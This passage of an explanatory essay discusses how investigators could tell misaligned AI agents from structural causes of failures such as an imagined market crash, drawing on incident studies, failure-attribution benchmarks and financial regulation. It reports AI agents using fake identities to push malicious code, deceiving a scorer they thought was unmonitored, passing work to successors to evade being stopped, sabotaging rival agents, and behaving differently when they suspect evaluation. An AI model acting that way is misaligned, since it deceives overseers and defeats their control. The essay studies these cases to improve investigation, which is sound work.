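So information about the victim made no difference but an instruction made a large one, which counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it had misjudged who the maintainer was. The model also gave many bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. If the model had been honestly confused, it would probably have made some errors in the other direction.

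Other models behaved as Mythos 5 did. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

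The main weakness of the replays is that their targets were simulated. A model that noticed this could attack without expecting to hurt anyone. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it showed too much awareness of the simulation. Awareness can also make a model look better. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, perhaps partly because it suspected a test of its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still treat bad conduct as important evidence when a model states that its surroundings are simulated, because models sometimes state this in real use too. In the original incident, Mythos 5 dismissed real people as part of the exercise, which supports this argument.

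Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Newer models do not always behave better, since UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

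### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Replaying one agent does not show how a group would behave. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of starting an attack by itself. A developer who tested it 100 times would probably see nothing wrong. But if 1,200 agents act independently, there is a 70% chance that at least one starts an attack. If the others tend to join whatever works, the group's conduct depends on its worst member and on how readily the rest follow. Anderson notes that, apart from Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of ability, developers' published safety documents contain no tests of groups.

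He cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can each be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction, while the group is not. In an invented example, each agent stops when told to, but first hands its unfinished work to another agent, as a conscientious employee would. If an operator stops the agents one at a time and keeps starting new ones for other jobs, the work never stops. Something similar happened on OpenAI's message board. The agent that founded the board, which nobody had ordered to stop, passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the new agent then directed hundreds of others.

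Shen and colleagues, also cited by Anderson, found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did as a single agent. The members of these organisations had not selected themselves by looking for ways to cheat, so the finding is relevant to the Hugging Face incident and supports the view that a group can make its members' conduct worse. However, an organisation that researchers set up may differ from one that agents form unprompted.

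Anderson describes two experiments from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. In one, agents shared a body of code but had slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. They often tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with malicious software. This was an emergent failure, since an agent working alone would have had no rival to sabotage. But the saboteurs chose a method that their operators would presumably have rejected, so the conflicting goals do not fully excuse them.

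In the other experiment, groups of agents found about as many software flaws as agents working separately with the same amount of computation. This suggests that a group is not always more capable than its members working separately. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the Hugging Face group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

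Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found that the risks are currently easy to reduce. He adds that this may be partly because it is hard to simulate the ideas that would spread in a real group.

### Stated reasons and real causes

Written reasoning seems to be a better guide to what an agent plans to do than to why it does it. The Hugging Face agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, apparently because they assumed it would not look at their reasoning. Their stated motive explains otherwise puzzling conduct, such as continuing for days after they had the answers. Thousands of messages and actions are consistent with that motive, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on any one agent's account.

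A reason that appears in a single transcript is weaker evidence. "Peers doing it" may have kept that agent going, or it may have justified something the agent would have done anyway. To find out, investigators would have to remove the peers' messages and run the agent again. Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar test on Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated, and the attacks continued when the evidence contradicted that claim. Reasoning can also omit the main point. In their replays, 43% to 89% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained no explicit thought about real-world harm.

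This is a problem for monitoring as well as investigations. A program that reads an agent's reasoning for signs of bad intent may find only a confident explanation of why the action is harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident for this reason.

Neither investigation could establish how training produced the conduct. Wijk and colleagues had agreed to leave that question out, and Järviniemi and colleagues would have needed detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. OpenAI studied its own training runs, but outsiders have not checked its conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

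Even a perfect replay of a market crash might not reveal an agent's aim. If investigators removed the other agents' sales from the replay and the agent then sold less, this would show that those sales had influenced it, but not whether it was obeying a loss limit or had learned to profit from panics.

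## What evidence would settle the cause?

To explain the crash imagined at the start, investigators would need to know which of the dozens of AI agents contributed to it and what goals those agents were pursuing. The table lists eight tests that could help. They are for a case in which investigators suspect that one agent learned to profit from panics, as Hall's Flo might, and the main alternative explanation is that many ordinary agents all obeyed their loss limits.

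| Test | Misalignment predicts | A structural cause predicts | How the test can mislead | Does it separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run each agent alone on the inputs it received | One agent sells more than its instructions call for | Every agent keeps to its instructions | The recorded prices already include the other agents' effects | No, it mainly locates a faulty agent |
| Replay the event with one agent removed or replaced by a different model | The fall shrinks | No single change matters much | Removing a large, well-behaved seller has the same effect | No, it only locates the agent |
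| Vary the number of similar agents | One agent pushes prices down even in a small crowd | The fall is severe only in a large crowd | All the copies may share the wrong aim | Partly: it measures how fragile the market is |
| Retrain without the suspected incentive | The harmful selling stops | The agents still sell together | Retraining changes other behaviour too | Yes, with a proper comparison |
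| Compare conduct when the agent believes it is watched and when it does not | It behaves worse unwatched | No difference | The agent may suspect a test | Yes, if there is a difference |
| Check whether it hid or misreported its actions | It misled its operator | Its reports are accurate | Poor record-keeping can look like concealment | Yes, if it misled its operator |
| Look for the same aim in unrelated tasks | It also creates crises elsewhere | It does not | The aim may be limited to trading | Fairly well, if the aim turns up |
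| Examine the model's internal workings | A plan to profit from panic drives the selling | The loss limit drives it | A model can represent an idea without acting on it | Potentially very well, but the methods are immature |

### Locating the agent

Rerunning an agent alone on its recorded inputs can expose a bug or a breach of instructions. If its operator allowed it to sell $2 million of shares and it sells $5 million, something is wrong with it, whatever other traders did. But inputs recorded during a crash include the falling prices. An agent obeying a loss limit and an agent trying to cause a panic would probably both sell in response, so this test may not distinguish them.

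Investigators can learn more by changing the inputs so that the two motives would lead to different actions. They could show the agent a market with plenty of buyers, where its losses have just reached its limit, and then a thin market with nervous traders, where its losses are still small. An agent that only obeys its limit would sell in the first market and hold in the second, whereas one that wants a panic would have more reason to sell in the second.

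Replaying the whole market once with the suspected agent and once without it would show very little, because AI agents do not always act the same way twice. Each version needs many runs. Suppose the market crashes in 8 of 10 replays with the agent and in 3 of 10 without it. If the agent made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 3.5% of the time, so this result would be decent evidence that the agent mattered.

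Removing an agent takes away both its money and its aim, so replacing it with a different model that has the same instructions, holdings and limits is more informative. If the market recovers without the agent but crashes again with the substitute, the size of the position probably caused the crash. If the substitute prevents the crash, the original model probably contributed something of its own, though the substitute may simply be slower or worse at trading. Testing several substitutes would help rule that out.

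Either kind of replay needs simulated traders that respond to the change, like those in Project Logos, and is only as reliable as those traders.

Varying the number of agents is a good way to measure feedback. In the earlier model of a market with equal systems, going from 50 systems to 100 makes the fall more than five times as large. An increase that steep shows that the market is fragile, but it doesn't rule out misalignment. A crowd of ordinary agents would amplify a misaligned agent's push just as it amplifies bad news, and if the agents were all copies of one system that had learned to profit from panics, adding copies would also make the fall larger.

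### Finding the aim

To test the suspected incentive directly, the developer could retrain the agent without rewarding profits made in panics, then replay the same afternoon with the new version. It should also train a second copy with the reward left in, because two runs of the same training can produce different behaviour. Anthropic did something similar, without the second copy, when it left its business training out of Claude Opus 4.8. Retraining a large model is expensive, but it costs much less if investigators suspect only the extra training that a trading firm added.

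Finding that an agent behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching is stronger evidence for misalignment than finding no difference is against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of misaligned agents would behave worse when they believed they were unwatched, and that 5% of well-aligned agents would seem to. Finding a difference would then multiply the odds of misalignment by 12, while finding none would multiply them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. A misaligned agent could behave the same in both conditions because it suspects a trap, or because, like the fraudulent trader in Shah and colleagues' example, it believes its trades are legitimate.

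Real records may offer a better comparison than a staged one. If the trading firm's monitoring failed on some days and the agent was told, investigators could compare the agent's trades on those days with its trades on similar days when the monitoring worked.

Concealment needs careful interpretation in a market because traders routinely hide their plans from one another, for example by splitting large orders into small ones. An agent misleading its own operator is more suspicious. If the agent recorded "loss limit reached" as the reason for a sale but the firm's accounts show losses well below the limit, that is strong evidence of a problem, though a bug could also produce a false entry. A missing entry is much weaker evidence, since honest operators can have gaps in their records too.

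Investigators could test whether the model pursues the same aim elsewhere by putting it in charge of a simulated warehouse where a shortage would raise its profits. They would also have to change its instructions, because a model told to make money by any means may cause shortages without having learned any unusual aim. If the firm had trained the model only on trading, a test without shortages would be weak evidence against such an aim, since behavior learned in trading might not carry over to a warehouse.

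The case for examining a model's internal workings rests partly on an experiment with a known answer. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included studying the model's internal activity and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only question the model from outside, failed. However, the teams knew they were looking for something suspicious, whereas a model involved in a real crash might have no hidden objective to find.

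To test whether the agent sold because its network represented a panic, investigators would have to suppress that representation and replay the afternoon's trading. If the agent stopped selling into the fall but otherwise traded normally, they would have good evidence that the representation had driven the selling. Finding the representation would not be enough, because any good trader needs the idea of a panic.

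Investigators should also be careful when combining results. If the agent passed the tests for unwatched conduct, concealment and unrelated tasks, and each result had a ratio of 0.42, multiplying the ratios would give 0.07 and nearly clear the agent. But the agent could have passed all three tests because it recognised the investigation, in which case the three passes together might be hardly stronger evidence than one.

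### Tracing failures from logs

With dozens of agents and millions of log entries to read, investigators would want software to do much of the searching, a task researchers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents worked together. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that Who&When contains 126 logs from automatically designed systems and 58 from one hand-built system, all labelled by human experts.

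Early accuracy at finding the faulty step was poor, at 25.5% and 8.8% on the two parts of the set, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). Naming the right agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, an agent may act many times, so a method can pick the right agent but the wrong step. In a market, that would mean finding the right firm but the wrong sale.

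*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a set defines the faulty step. An investigator corrects a single step, leaves everything before it unchanged and reruns the rest. If the task now succeeds, that step was a decisive error, and the earliest decisive error counts as the cause. This is a but-for test, so it can miss a mistake when another one would also have made the task fail.

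Their own method, also called ReCast, beat every other method in their comparison. A language model reads the log, and a smaller network uses the reader's internal activity at each step to score how likely that step is to be the cause. This activity comes from the model reading the log and not from the agents that failed, so it doesn't reveal what those agents wanted. The results varied widely:

| Set of failures | Trained on the same set? | Random guess | ReCast |
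|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed teams | No | 16% | 45% |
| Who&When, hand-built team | No | 6% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | No | 13% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | No | 6% | 27% |
| AFTraj-2K | Yes | 11% | 84% |
| Who&When Pro | Yes | 26% | 91% |

The lower figures are probably a better guide to how these methods would perform on a market crash, since nobody would have hundreds of labelled crashes from the same market to train on. The methods could still shorten a search. On the Captain-Agent logs, the labelled step was among ReCast's top five choices 78% of the time.

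Another reason to distrust the high scores is that the Who&When Pro researchers created failures by inserting an error into a run, which can leave traces unrelated to why the run failed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined one of the dataset's systems, in which the agents' written reasoning stopped after the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these cases scored almost perfectly, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Xu and Gao did not test ReCast, so its 91% may partly reflect real skill.

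The results for AFTraj, which mixes inserted errors with natural ones, are more worrying for accident investigation. A simple program that checked the wording of one step at a time found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. A method can therefore score well because of how researchers made the failures, and then do badly on real ones.

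*POIROT* (2026) tests the setting most similar to the imagined crash. Its method uses a system's own agents as auditors, and it was tested on TradingAgents, in which several language models make trading decisions together. Across six kinds of inserted fault, with 17 trials of each, the auditors found the faulty part in 48–67% of trials, depending on the language model, compared with 33–54% for one model working alone. Every fault lay in a single part, which makes the task easier than explaining a crash. If one of the agents were misaligned, it would also be one of the auditors investigating the failure.

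Some failures have no single correct label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduced a set of 289 expert-labelled cases that allows for several defensible answers. Such answers are hard to score. On another set, in which more than one agent could be at fault, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49% on a lenient measure, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50%. When only the exact list of faulty agents counted, GPT-4.1 scored 21% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%. After a crash, the claim that every system contributed is similarly hard to refute unless investigators must also identify which systems were not involved.

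All these methods start with a log of the whole failure. After a market crash, nobody would have one.

### Who holds the evidence

The evidence needed for the eight tests would be spread among at least four kinds of organisation:

- Exchanges have the orders and trades.
- Trading firms have the agents' instructions, risk limits and stored reasoning.
- Model developers have the models themselves, their earlier versions and the training data.
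- Cloud companies may have records of when each agent ran and whether its connection failed.

A trading firm could show that its agent had exceeded a limit, but it usually couldn't retrain the underlying model. The developer could retrain it but might not know which trades it had made. A full replay would also need the cooperation of rival firms. Each party would have a reason to favour some explanations. A developer would prefer to blame the market, while a trading firm might prefer to blame the developer.

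### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The United States has done more than most countries to collect the exchanges' part of the evidence. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails*, the agency proposed a central record on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the flash crash, and adopted the rule in 2012, but the exchanges did not report that the system was complete until July 2024.

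The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) covers US shares and listed options. It records when a broker receives or creates an order, where the order goes, and any change, cancellation or trade that follows, then links these events into a single history. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, or about 600 billion per trading day, roughly ten times the daily volume the original plan allowed for.

Such a record would have answered some of the questions about the 2010 flash crash. For shares, the CAT contains cancellations and a code for each customer, so regulators could find out who withdrew bids during a fall. But the crash began in E-mini futures, which the CAT does not cover.

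Trading records don't include the reasons for an order, so a sale to stay within a loss limit and a sale to start a panic would look the same. The customer code identifies whose order it was but not which model chose it, so one agent trading for a thousand customers could look like a thousand separate traders.

Cost and privacy have dominated the debate about the CAT. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $56 million a year to run. The initial 2025 budget was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget, after savings, was about $156 million. In January 2026 the SEC allowed the exchanges to remove customers' names, addresses and years of birth from the system, so regulators must now request them separately from brokers. The change protects investors if the database leaks, but it slows investigations.

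On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and paying for it with money from Congress. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that brokers would continue to send in much the same data. The American Securities Association, which had called the CAT a "honeypot" of investors' information, welcomed the plan. According to *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026), 29 exchanges and associations currently run the system, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027.

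The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds, while price changes travel from Chicago to New York in a few milliseconds. The record would be precise enough to show the minute when a wave of selling began, but often not which of two fast agents in different firms sold first.

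### Identifiers, registers, logs and investigators

Giving each AI agent an identifier is one way to link orders to the models behind them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) examines this idea, together with activity logs and real-time monitoring. Finance has a partial precedent in EU rules that took effect in 2018, which required investment firms to name the algorithm behind a trade in their reports to regulators.

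To help investigators explain a crash, the identifier would need to include the underlying model and its version. Otherwise, 20 agents built on one model would appear as 20 unrelated names, and investigators would not know which agents to vary or replace in a simulation. Firms could reasonably worry that rivals would work out their strategies from the identifiers, which is a good reason to show the identifiers only to regulators. It is also hard to check that an agent is running the model listed in its identifier.

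Identifiers help after a failure, but a register could show beforehand which systems might interact. Chiodo and Müller propose registering algorithmic systems in phases, licensing their developers and deployers, and monitoring the systems in use. They argue that firms often cannot find out what other systems are operating around their own. Their proposal covers more than AI, which makes sense given how much trouble two simple pricing programs caused on Amazon. But a register that included every such program would be enormous, and the cost would fall hardest on small firms. It would also reveal little about how the systems react to each other unless owners disclosed the rules their systems follow.

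Storing old models is fairly inexpensive, since a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. To rerun an agent, investigators would also need its instructions, its memory, the tools it used and the information it received. These records can be far larger than the model and may contain customers' private messages and financial details. Stored models would also need protection, because someone could steal one that is good at hacking.

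The SEC's proposal would make firms keep records of their clock checks for at least three years. Three years might be too short for agents' records, since the US government took almost five years to name Navinder Sarao.

Complete records help only if investigators can see them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI invited outside researchers in for six days, but it did so voluntarily and on its own terms. An investigator with legal powers could demand the records from every firm involved. In aviation, the US National Transportation Safety Board can compel companies to hand over evidence, and the law bars its conclusions about the cause of an accident from lawsuits for damages. A similar bar for AI incidents would give firms less reason to insist that a failure was structural.

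Trading firms have successfully resisted this kind of access before. In 2015 the CFTC proposed requiring them to keep their source code available for its staff to inspect without a subpoena. The firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret. The agency narrowed the proposal the next year and withdrew it in 2020. As a compromise, investigators could run their tests on the firm's premises and take away only the results. That would protect the code, but other experts could not check the work.

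### Cases that no test would settle

Some evidence disappears before anyone thinks to preserve it. By the time investigators arrive, a developer may have replaced the model, and an agent that learns from each day's trading will have learned from the crash itself. Tests of the new version give only indirect evidence about the old one. If the new version sells in the same way, that suggests the old one might have had the same aim. If it doesn't, the update may have removed the aim, or the aim may never have existed.

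A market can also be so unstable that identifying the trigger isn't useful. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the market on 6 May 2010 may have been near a critical point, at which any of millions of actions could have started the slide. If each replay of the imagined crash began with a different agent's sale, it would be partly luck which agent triggered the original. Investigators could still establish that the market was fragile and test the agent that sold first, but selling first would be poor evidence that the agent had a wrong aim.

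In other cases, investigators might know everything an agent did and why, yet still disagree about whether to call it misaligned. If Flo's owners had asked only for profit and never considered panics, no experiment on Flo could show what they would have wanted it to do in one. Their emails might help, but they may never have formed a view.

Finally, the harm may have needed both a flawed aim and a fragile market. Imagine that perfect replays gave these results:

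| | Sturdy market | Fragile market |
|---|---|---|
| Without Flo | 1% fall | 3% fall |
| With Flo | 2% fall | 8% fall |

Flo adds one percentage point to the fall in a sturdy market, and fragility adds two without Flo. Together they add seven, so four of those points appear only when both are present. Shapley's method would split the four equally, but that split comes from the method's rule, not from evidence about the crash. The replays already show all there is to know about the size of each effect. Removing Flo would have limited the fall to 3%, and making the market sturdier would have limited it to 2%.

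## How much should an unexplained failure change beliefs and policy?

Investigators could need years to run replays like these, if they can run them at all. Long before they finish, people will form views about whether the crash shows that AI agents are dangerous, and regulators will have to decide what to do.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator sees a 20% chance that the agents trading in a market are misaligned. She expects a crash in 6% of years if they are misaligned and in 5% of years if they are not, because markets also crash for other reasons. Then a crash happens. To update her view, she multiplies the odds of misalignment by the likelihood ratio. Her odds were 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and the ratio is 6/5:

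0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, which is a probability of 0.30/1.30, or 23%

Later, investigators discover something that is twenty times as likely if the agents are misaligned, such as false explanations that the agents gave their own operators:

0.30 × 20 = 6, which is a probability of 6/7, or 86%

The investigation should change her estimate even if it finds nothing. If investigators would find such false explanations in 40% of cases with misaligned agents and 2% of cases without, a thorough search that found none would lower her estimate from 23% to about 16%, which is lower than it was before the crash.

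Anyone who treats the crash alone as proof is assuming a very different ratio. For one crash to raise the probability of misaligned agents from 20% to 86%, a crash would have to be 24 times as likely with them as without them. If misaligned agents caused a crash in 6% of years, markets without them could crash only once in 400 years. But US shares had sudden crashes in both 2010 and 2015, before AI agents were trading.

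But people who dismiss the crash as an ordinary market event have no reason to lower their estimate either. A 20% chance that the agents have the wrong aims was a serious problem before the crash and still is.

The regulator might also ask whether misalignment caused this particular crash. If misaligned agents add crashes without preventing any, five of every six crashes in a market with misaligned agents would have happened anyway. So the chance that misalignment caused this one is only a sixth of 23%, or about 4%. Discovering the false explanations raises that chance to only 14%, unless something ties those explanations to the sales that day.

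The crash is much better evidence about whether the market was fragile. Suppose the regulator had put the chance of fragility at 30%, and expected a crash in 15% of years if the market was fragile and 1% if it was not. These figures imply the same overall chance of a crash as before, 5.2% a year.

| | Before the crash | After the crash | After the false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents are misaligned | 20% | 23% | 86% |
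| Misalignment made the difference | – | 4% | 14% |
| The market is fragile | 30% | 87% | 87% |

She therefore has good reason to strengthen the market immediately, but the case for a safeguard that helps only against misaligned agents has barely changed. If such a safeguard would prevent $100 million of losses in a market with misaligned agents, it was worth up to $20 million before the crash and is worth up to $23 million now.

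### Is a structural failure any less alarming?

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), gives reasons to worry even if investigators conclude that every agent was doing what its owner wanted. It describes several ways in which AI could destroy humanity without any single person or system being the cause.

He is mainly concerned with processes that carry on regardless of who performs each step. He compares them to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and that person catches up. In his central story, companies automate their management because those that don't fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. He then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before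 managers, and it ends the same way because competition drives both versions.

Critch also imagines a "flash war" between two countries that have set their weapons to retaliate automatically. One country's detection system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, and so would ending the standoff. He concludes that an event can be an accident and also have a structural cause.

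If he is right, a structural crash is itself a warning, because it shows on a small scale how systems that each serve their owners can cause harm together.

Several others, including the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, disagreed. They thought the largest dangers lie in the aims of individual systems. They argued that an AI that really served a company's shareholders would not keep building factories while the shareholders ran out of food, or would at least warn them. On this reading, Critch's companies are misaligned in the ordinary sense.

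Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might tell its AI chief executive to stop checking in with it because rival companies had dropped their check-ins and were moving faster. The AI would be following instructions, but its decisions would gradually drift from what the board wanted. Every board might wish the others would slow down.

Trading firms could easily face the same pressure, since an agent that waits for approval will lose trades to one that does not. But a market crash supports only the beginning of Critch's argument, by showing that feedback between well-behaved programs can do damage within minutes. The disaster he describes also requires the process to continue for years while governments fail to stop it, whereas exchanges can halt trading and prices often recover by themselves. One reader of his post objected that large companies can remain inefficient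 for a long time, and that customers may resist automation.

Experts seem to take both kinds of danger seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 of them in late 2025. They gave dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers or states the same average score for expected severity, 3.49 out of 5. They also placed finance among the three most vulnerable sectors. But these are opinions about AI in general, so they are weak evidence about any particular crash.

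The diagnosis matters most because the remedies differ. Limits on price moves would not change the goal Flo had learned, and it might look for panics in another market without them. Better training would not help a market full of Vals, because each already does what its owner wants. The wrong remedy can also do harm, as when Knight Capital removed the new code from the seven servers that were working.

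Critch describes work on the aims of individual systems as complementary to work on the pressures between them, and he seems to think both are necessary. He and his critics mostly disagree about which deserves more effort.

### Sudden and gradual failure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expects AI to go wrong gradually at first. He thinks trial and error will make AI very good at goals people can measure, such as reducing reported crimes, but less good at what they want, such as preventing crime. As more decisions depend on such measures, people will slowly lose the ability to steer their society.

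The sudden failure comes from systems that seek influence. Training might produce some of them by accident, and they would perform well in tests because good performance earns them trust and responsibility. Then, during a war, a cyberattack or another shock, a few automated systems fail. Their failure makes the shock worse, more systems fail, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they no longer gain from it.

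Christiano writes that the immediate results might be hard to distinguish from any other breakdown of a complex system. For him, the key difference is that powerful systems remain afterwards and people probably cannot get rid of them. The quick recovery in the imagined crash is therefore reassuring in one respect, because if firms could switch off their agents that evening, this was not the disaster he describes.

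It is much weaker evidence that the agents were aligned. In Christiano's account, systems that seek influence make themselves useful and look harmless for as long as that serves them, so they might cause no more crashes than honest agents until the one that matters. The likelihood ratio for an ordinary crash would then be about one, and the regulator's 20% estimate would not change. A run of calm years would not lower it either.

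The gradual failure he describes also makes the diagnosis harder, because he sees no clear line between a system pursuing a poor measure of what people want and one that has stopped pursuing the measure. Flo's makers may have rewarded profit and got a system that pursues profit, or Flo may have come to pursue panics even when they lose money.

Christiano also warns that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one. Market safeguards can have this side effect. If a trading halt stops a fall at 3% that would otherwise have reached 8%, investors are better off, but fewer people will ask why the fall started. Regulators could reduce this problem by investigating falls that were cut short by halts as carefully as those that were not.

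### When a warning is ambiguous

Comparisons of past disasters suggest that international agreements are more likely when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, a trusted institution already exists, political interests align and a solution is ready. Many people who work on AI policy expect a warning shot to persuade governments to act, but that seems to depend on these conditions.

The Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 met these conditions well. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later, and it clearly came from a Soviet reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both sides of the Cold War trusted. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding treaties, one on giving early notice of accidents and one on helping after them.

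Covid-19 did far more damage than Chernobyl, but governments disputed whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which has no direct means of enforcement. A crash involving AI agents from dozens of firms would probably resemble Covid-19 more than Chernobyl in this respect, because each country could blame another's firms, models or market rules.

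A clear cause is not enough to produce binding rules. Nobody doubted where the radiation from Fukushima came from in 2011, and the accident had the same severity rating as Chernobyl, but it led only to a non-binding plan. These cases are also too few and too different to show how much each condition matters.

Some AI safety researchers want to prepare for ambiguous warnings by deciding in advance which evidence would justify which response, because panic and self-interest would make that decision harder after a crash. Others worry more about exaggeration. If campaigners blamed a crash on misaligned AI and investigators then traced it to ordinary loss limits, fewer people would listen next time. In the regulator's example, someone who declared the agents misaligned right after the crash would be wrong about three times in four.

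### The rules that followed the flash crash

US regulators acted on the 2010 flash crash before its cause was clear. On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved rules that paused trading in certain shares whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. On 10 September, the SEC (2010) extended these pauses to about a thousand large companies' shares and to some exchange-traded funds (funds like SPY that investors trade as shares). The official report on the crash came out almost three weeks later.

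The cause was still in dispute when the SEC approved a more refined system on 31 May 2012. Its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains the system, which gave each share a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band was 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for most others, and twice as wide around the opening and close, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (2012). If the best bid or offer stayed at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share paused for five minutes.

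Regulators also revised the market-wide circuit breaker, which halts trading in all shares after a large fall. Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility* notes that the old breaker had halted trading only once, in 1997, and not during the flash crash. The new rules lowered the first threshold from a 10% fall to 7%, so the imagined 8% fall would probably trigger a halt.

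This seems to contradict the idea that a warning must have a clear cause before anyone acts on it, but the task was easier than reaching an international agreement. One country's regulators already had the necessary powers, exchanges already knew how to halt trading, and nobody needed a theory of the crash to see that Accenture shares should not trade at one cent. The SEC also adopted the rules as trials, and gave the new market-wide breaker the same end date as the price bands so that regulators would have to review both (SEC, 2012).

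The new rules did not address one suspected cause, Navinder Sarao's fake orders. He kept placing them until 2015, because a price band doesn't stop anyone from misleading other traders. Similarly, a rule that limited the damage from a crash could leave a misaligned agent in the market for years.

### August 2015

On 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy set off heavy selling around the world, which severely tested the price bands. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts that day in 327 exchange-traded products, about four each. The SEC's preliminary study found that the markets' opening procedures and trading rules worsened the turmoil.

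The safeguards interfered with one another. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes funds whose prices plunged while nearly half of the stocks they held had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, because other safeguards had delayed trading in those stocks. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but they can't sell stocks that aren't trading or be sure what those stocks are worth. Without arbitrage, a fund's price can keep falling until it reaches the edge of its price band and trading pauses.

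Delayed openings cannot explain all the volatility, since a fund that tracked Nasdaq-listed shares also swung wildly. The bands move with recent prices, so a share can fall to the edge of its band, pause, reopen lower and fall again.

The rules of 2010 and 2012 were probably better than none, since a pause gives buyers time to appear. But regulators had designed the bands mainly for individual securities, and the trouble in 2015 came from the links between them. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* credits the bands with protecting investors but concludes that the day showed a need for further changes. If regulators had known exactly how liquidity disappeared in 2010, they might have anticipated this problem.

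### What the Bank of England is considering

The Bank of England has begun preparing for AI agents before any crash involving them. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee accused the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. In her speech that June, Breeden said that regulators had to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain the behaviour of AI models, as well as whether each firm can use them well.

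She warned that similar reactions would be more dangerous if agents' objectives had drifted. That warning covers both possible causes of the imagined crash and is consistent with the idea that a crash can require both wrong objectives and a fragile market.

Breeden did not announce new rules. She raised two ideas that simulations such as Project Logos could help to assess:

- **Kill switches** that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.
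- **Public policy aims** that developers would build into the agents' own objectives, so that an agent would give some weight to keeping markets stable as well as to making money.

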